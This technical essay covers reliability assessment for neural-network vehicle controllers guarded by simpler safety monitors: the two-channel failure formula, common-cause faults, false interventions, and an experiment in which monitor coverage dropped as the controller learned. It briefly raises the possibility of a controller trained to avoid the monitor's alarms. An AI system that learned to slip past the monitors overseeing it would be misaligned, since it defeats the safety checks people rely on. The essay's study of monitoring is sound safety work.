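An assessor who cannot justify a strong prior for a neural network may be able to justify one for a simpler part that guards it. The network is the *controller*, which drives the vehicle. A separate safety monitor checks one stated condition, such as whether the vehicle could still stop before the obstacle ahead. If the controller is about to break that condition, the monitor overrides it and brakes. The assessor then applies the strong prior to the monitor, and the controller only needs a level of reliability that testing can demonstrate.

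### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

The calculation behind this design comes from Sizewell B, where either the main protection system or the simpler hardware one could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, but the hardware system might have had no design faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how to combine the failure rate of a system like the main one, channel A, with the probability that a system like the hardware one, channel B, is "perfect", meaning fault-free.

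Let $p_A$ be channel A's pfd and $p_B$ the probability that channel B is imperfect, which is $1-P_0$. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most

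$$0.0001 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. By the classical calculation, supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take about three million failure-free demands. Supporting A's share of it takes about 30,000, and the rest comes from analysing B.

Multiplying the two failure rates would not be valid. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two channels fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.001, and the product is one in a million. But if one channel has failed, the demand must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product.

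A failure of channel A is also evidence that the demand is hard, but it is not evidence about whether channel B has a fault, because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Hard demands could make an imperfect B more likely to fail, but the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The figure of one in a million is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B adds nothing and the system fails once in 10,000 demands. If a company builds thousands of vehicles with the same monitor, the same possibility will hold for all of them.

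### Doubt about the two numbers

An assessor doesn't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and the same discovery can change both estimates. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the system must do, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Multiplying the average estimates can then be far too optimistic. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance of a shared misunderstanding that makes both channels fail on every demand, and that otherwise $p_A$ is 0.0001 and $p_B$ is 0.01. Multiplying the averages gives about two failures in a million demands, but the correct figure is about 101 in a million.

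Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

They consider one in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for $C$, which is also the recommended limit for such claims in British civil nuclear systems. With a $p_A$ of one in 1,000 and a $p_B$ of one in 100, the system's pfd is about two in 100,000. Improving both to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000, almost all of it from the common faults.

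Littlewood and Povyakalo examined the same problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Their rule, as Littlewood and Rushby report it, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that $p_B$ is below 0.01 can be 85% sure that the system's pfd is below one in a million, however the two beliefs are related. But the rule sets no limit on the pfd in the other 15% of cases, so it does not give a useful average pfd. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement for perfection to "quasi-perfection", which helps an assessor who believes a monitor is extremely reliable but will not call it faultless.

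### Interventions that were not needed

A vehicle's controller works continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the formula to rates. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the controller's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. If the controller breaks a safety condition once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the rate is at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, plus the shared failures.

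The monitor also introduces a risk because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately by multiplying the probability that the monitor has a fault of this kind by how often such a fault would make it intervene. The controller's reliability does not reduce this risk, because needless braking can do harm even when the controller is working correctly, whereas a missed danger does harm only when the controller errs.

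Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it brake needlessly once every 100 hours, and that one needless stop in 50 causes a crash. The expected rate of such crashes is two per million hours, twice the rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses. The vehicle is still much safer than without the monitor, but most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking.

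Even a monitor with no programming faults can intervene wrongly if its safety condition is a poor sign of danger. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the displays.

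Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel in the tanks feeding its engines, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the low level, but the aircraft's warning system used its reading only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and would rarely raise a false one.

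### How training can make a monitor less effective

Engineers often describe a monitor by its *coverage*, the proportion of the controller's dangerous situations that the monitor resolves. If they could measure coverage once and reuse the figure after every update, they would have to retest only the controller. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether coverage stays the same as a controller learns.

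The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and five versions of one neural-network controller, saved at different points in its training. The monitor was conventional software that used a simulated lidar, a sensor the controller did not use. It compared two successive lidar measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if there was too little distance left to stop.

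Each controller drove 2,400 trips without the monitor. The trips combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations, and each ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every trip with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If they had let it brake earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the danger they wanted to test.

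The table shows the results for the first, second and fifth controllers in the lightest traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Lightest | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Lightest | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
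| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice the vehicles, controller 5 crashed 26% less often than controller 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Controller 5 had learned to handle many of the situations the monitor could resolve, so the monitor could resolve a smaller share of its remaining errors. An engineer who had measured coverage with controller 2 and reused it for controller 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

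The same effect could matter more for a very good monitor. If its coverage drops from 99% to 98%, the number of unresolved dangers doubles unless the controller also creates fewer dangers.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was unrealistically unsafe, and they studied only one controller's training and one monitor. Each figure for the controllers alone is based on at most 600 crashes, so the 4% increase in the lightest traffic could be due to chance, though the drop in coverage from 76% to 57% is much too large to be. Salako and Muhammad later drew on the method of recording and replaying trips to explain how assessors can judge whether an intervention was needed, but they did not repeat the experiment.

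The monitor made every version of the car safer, but the experiment's design guaranteed this because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although several in a row may have had the same cause. A real car that braked for each false alarm would be unusable and probably dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues leave crashes caused by the monitor to later work. They also ask whether training a controller to avoid the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further, since the controller might learn to avoid only the errors that the monitor can detect.

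### Why a monitor may not shorten the test

Suppose a controller creates one dangerous situation every 10,000 miles and the monitor resolves 99.9% of them, leaving one crash every ten million miles. Showing this rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million miles without a crash. Testing the parts separately seems to require far less, with 30,000 miles for the controller and 3,000 simulated dangerous situations for the monitor.

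But the simulated dangers have to match the kind and frequency of those the current controller creates. If it creates one every 10,000 miles, it would have to drive 30 million miles to produce 3,000 of them, so the saving disappears. Bishop and colleagues conclude that adding a monitor does not reduce the effort of demonstrating a road vehicle's safety statistically. Terrosi and colleagues recommend assessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part.

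A perfect monitor would avoid this problem, because it would resolve every danger that any controller could create. Retraining the controller would change $p_A$ but not $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby's result therefore still holds after an update, unlike a measured coverage, as long as engineers have verified the monitor for every situation the new controller might cause. A monitor known to miss a quarter of dangers is certainly imperfect, so its $p_B$ is 1 and adding it to the vehicle does not improve the formula's result.

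A perfect monitor must also act in time. For example, to limit the car's speed before a blind corner, it needs advance information about the corner.

### From mines to public roads

Besides mine trucks, Bishop and colleagues mention autonomous factory cranes and driverless metro trains as vehicles that work in protected environments. Such vehicles may still need to be extremely safe, for instance if they carry dangerous material through a chemical plant, but their owners are under less pressure to keep changing them. If the owner keeps people out and limits speeds, "stop before any object in the way" may be an adequate rule for the monitor.

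On a public road, the same rule would stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, or for an oncoming car that is about to follow its own lane around a bend. A useful monitor has to recognise objects and predict what they will do, which generally requires machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that any system interacting with the world needs a model of it to calculate what to do, and argues that nobody can assure the model's accuracy if a neural network builds it. A monitor that calculates the stopping distance perfectly may still let the car hit a pedestrian whom the network has left out of the model.

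A learned monitor may also fail in the same situations as the controller. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that learns to predict when another learned component's output is risky, and can then trigger a switch to a backup system or restrict the vehicle's operation. The monitor receives the same inputs as that component. If low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, neither can detect the pedestrian. The monitor may still predict that glare makes errors likely, but only if its training has prepared it for such images.

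Using different sensors helps, but the same conditions can still degrade both, as fog does to lidar and cameras. Even a small proportion of shared failures matters. If the controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and 2% of those failures come from conditions that also defeat the monitor, shared failures alone occur twice in a million hours. That is double the rate of one in a million calculated by multiplying 0.0001 by 0.01.

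### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two approaches to making AI-based systems safe. In the *dependability* approach, engineers trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with guards that they can assure. In the *trustworthiness* approach, they try to establish confidence in the learned parts themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, but concede that guards for road vehicles may need learned perception. They regard Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, as speculative.

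In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. Their main reason is that testing alone is not enough for a critical system. Engineers also have to know how the system works, how it can fail and why it has the properties it needs, and they can't know this about a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby also want several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. A safety case should set out the argument for the whole system, and they recommend Assurance 2.0 for this.

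Bloomfield and Rushby extend this advice to systems built around language models. Conventional software can check some answers that only AI could have produced. For example, a short program can verify that a delivery plan visits every address on time, even if finding the plan was hard. For tasks such as research or correspondence, it is hard even to define a correct answer, so the checker will probably need AI too. They say such a checker should differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable.

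That requirement is also a good argument for assuring learned parts directly, because someone has to demonstrate the checker's reliability. The two-channel formula also needs such evidence. In the example that gives one failure in a million, the monitor reduces the risk by a factor of 100, but the controller has to provide the other factor of 10,000. Sometimes a monitor also has no safe action to take. A car can't always stop safely on a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop at all in flight, so safety then depends on whatever continues to steer.

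*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) takes the direct approach of defining assurance as justified confidence that a system or component has the required properties. It expresses that confidence through measurable quantities, such as a sensor's accuracy, and their uncertainty. According to the paper, however, safety is largely meaningful only for a whole system. A network that locates pedestrians to within half a metre may be safe in a slow delivery robot but dangerous in a fast car.

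Direct evidence can realistically support the factor of 10,000 in the example, but not a rate of one failure in a billion. So if a mine truck has a simple, independent monitor, a moderate failure rate for the controller and a strong prior for the monitor can together meet a requirement that neither could meet alone.

When Littlewood and Rushby wrote, aircraft guidelines already allowed a similar division, in which a level A function could combine a level C main channel with a level A monitor. In principle, this could let a learned component contribute to a level A function, even though European regulators will not at first accept learned components at level A. The monitor would have to work without machine learning, and the aircraft would have to remain safe after the monitor switched the learned component off.

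If a car's monitor also relies on learned perception, both channels are fallible, and the assessor can no longer multiply the controller's failure rate by the monitor's probability of imperfection. Separate tests of the two networks show how often each one fails, but the assessor also has to find out how often they fail together, and do so again whenever the developers retrain either network.
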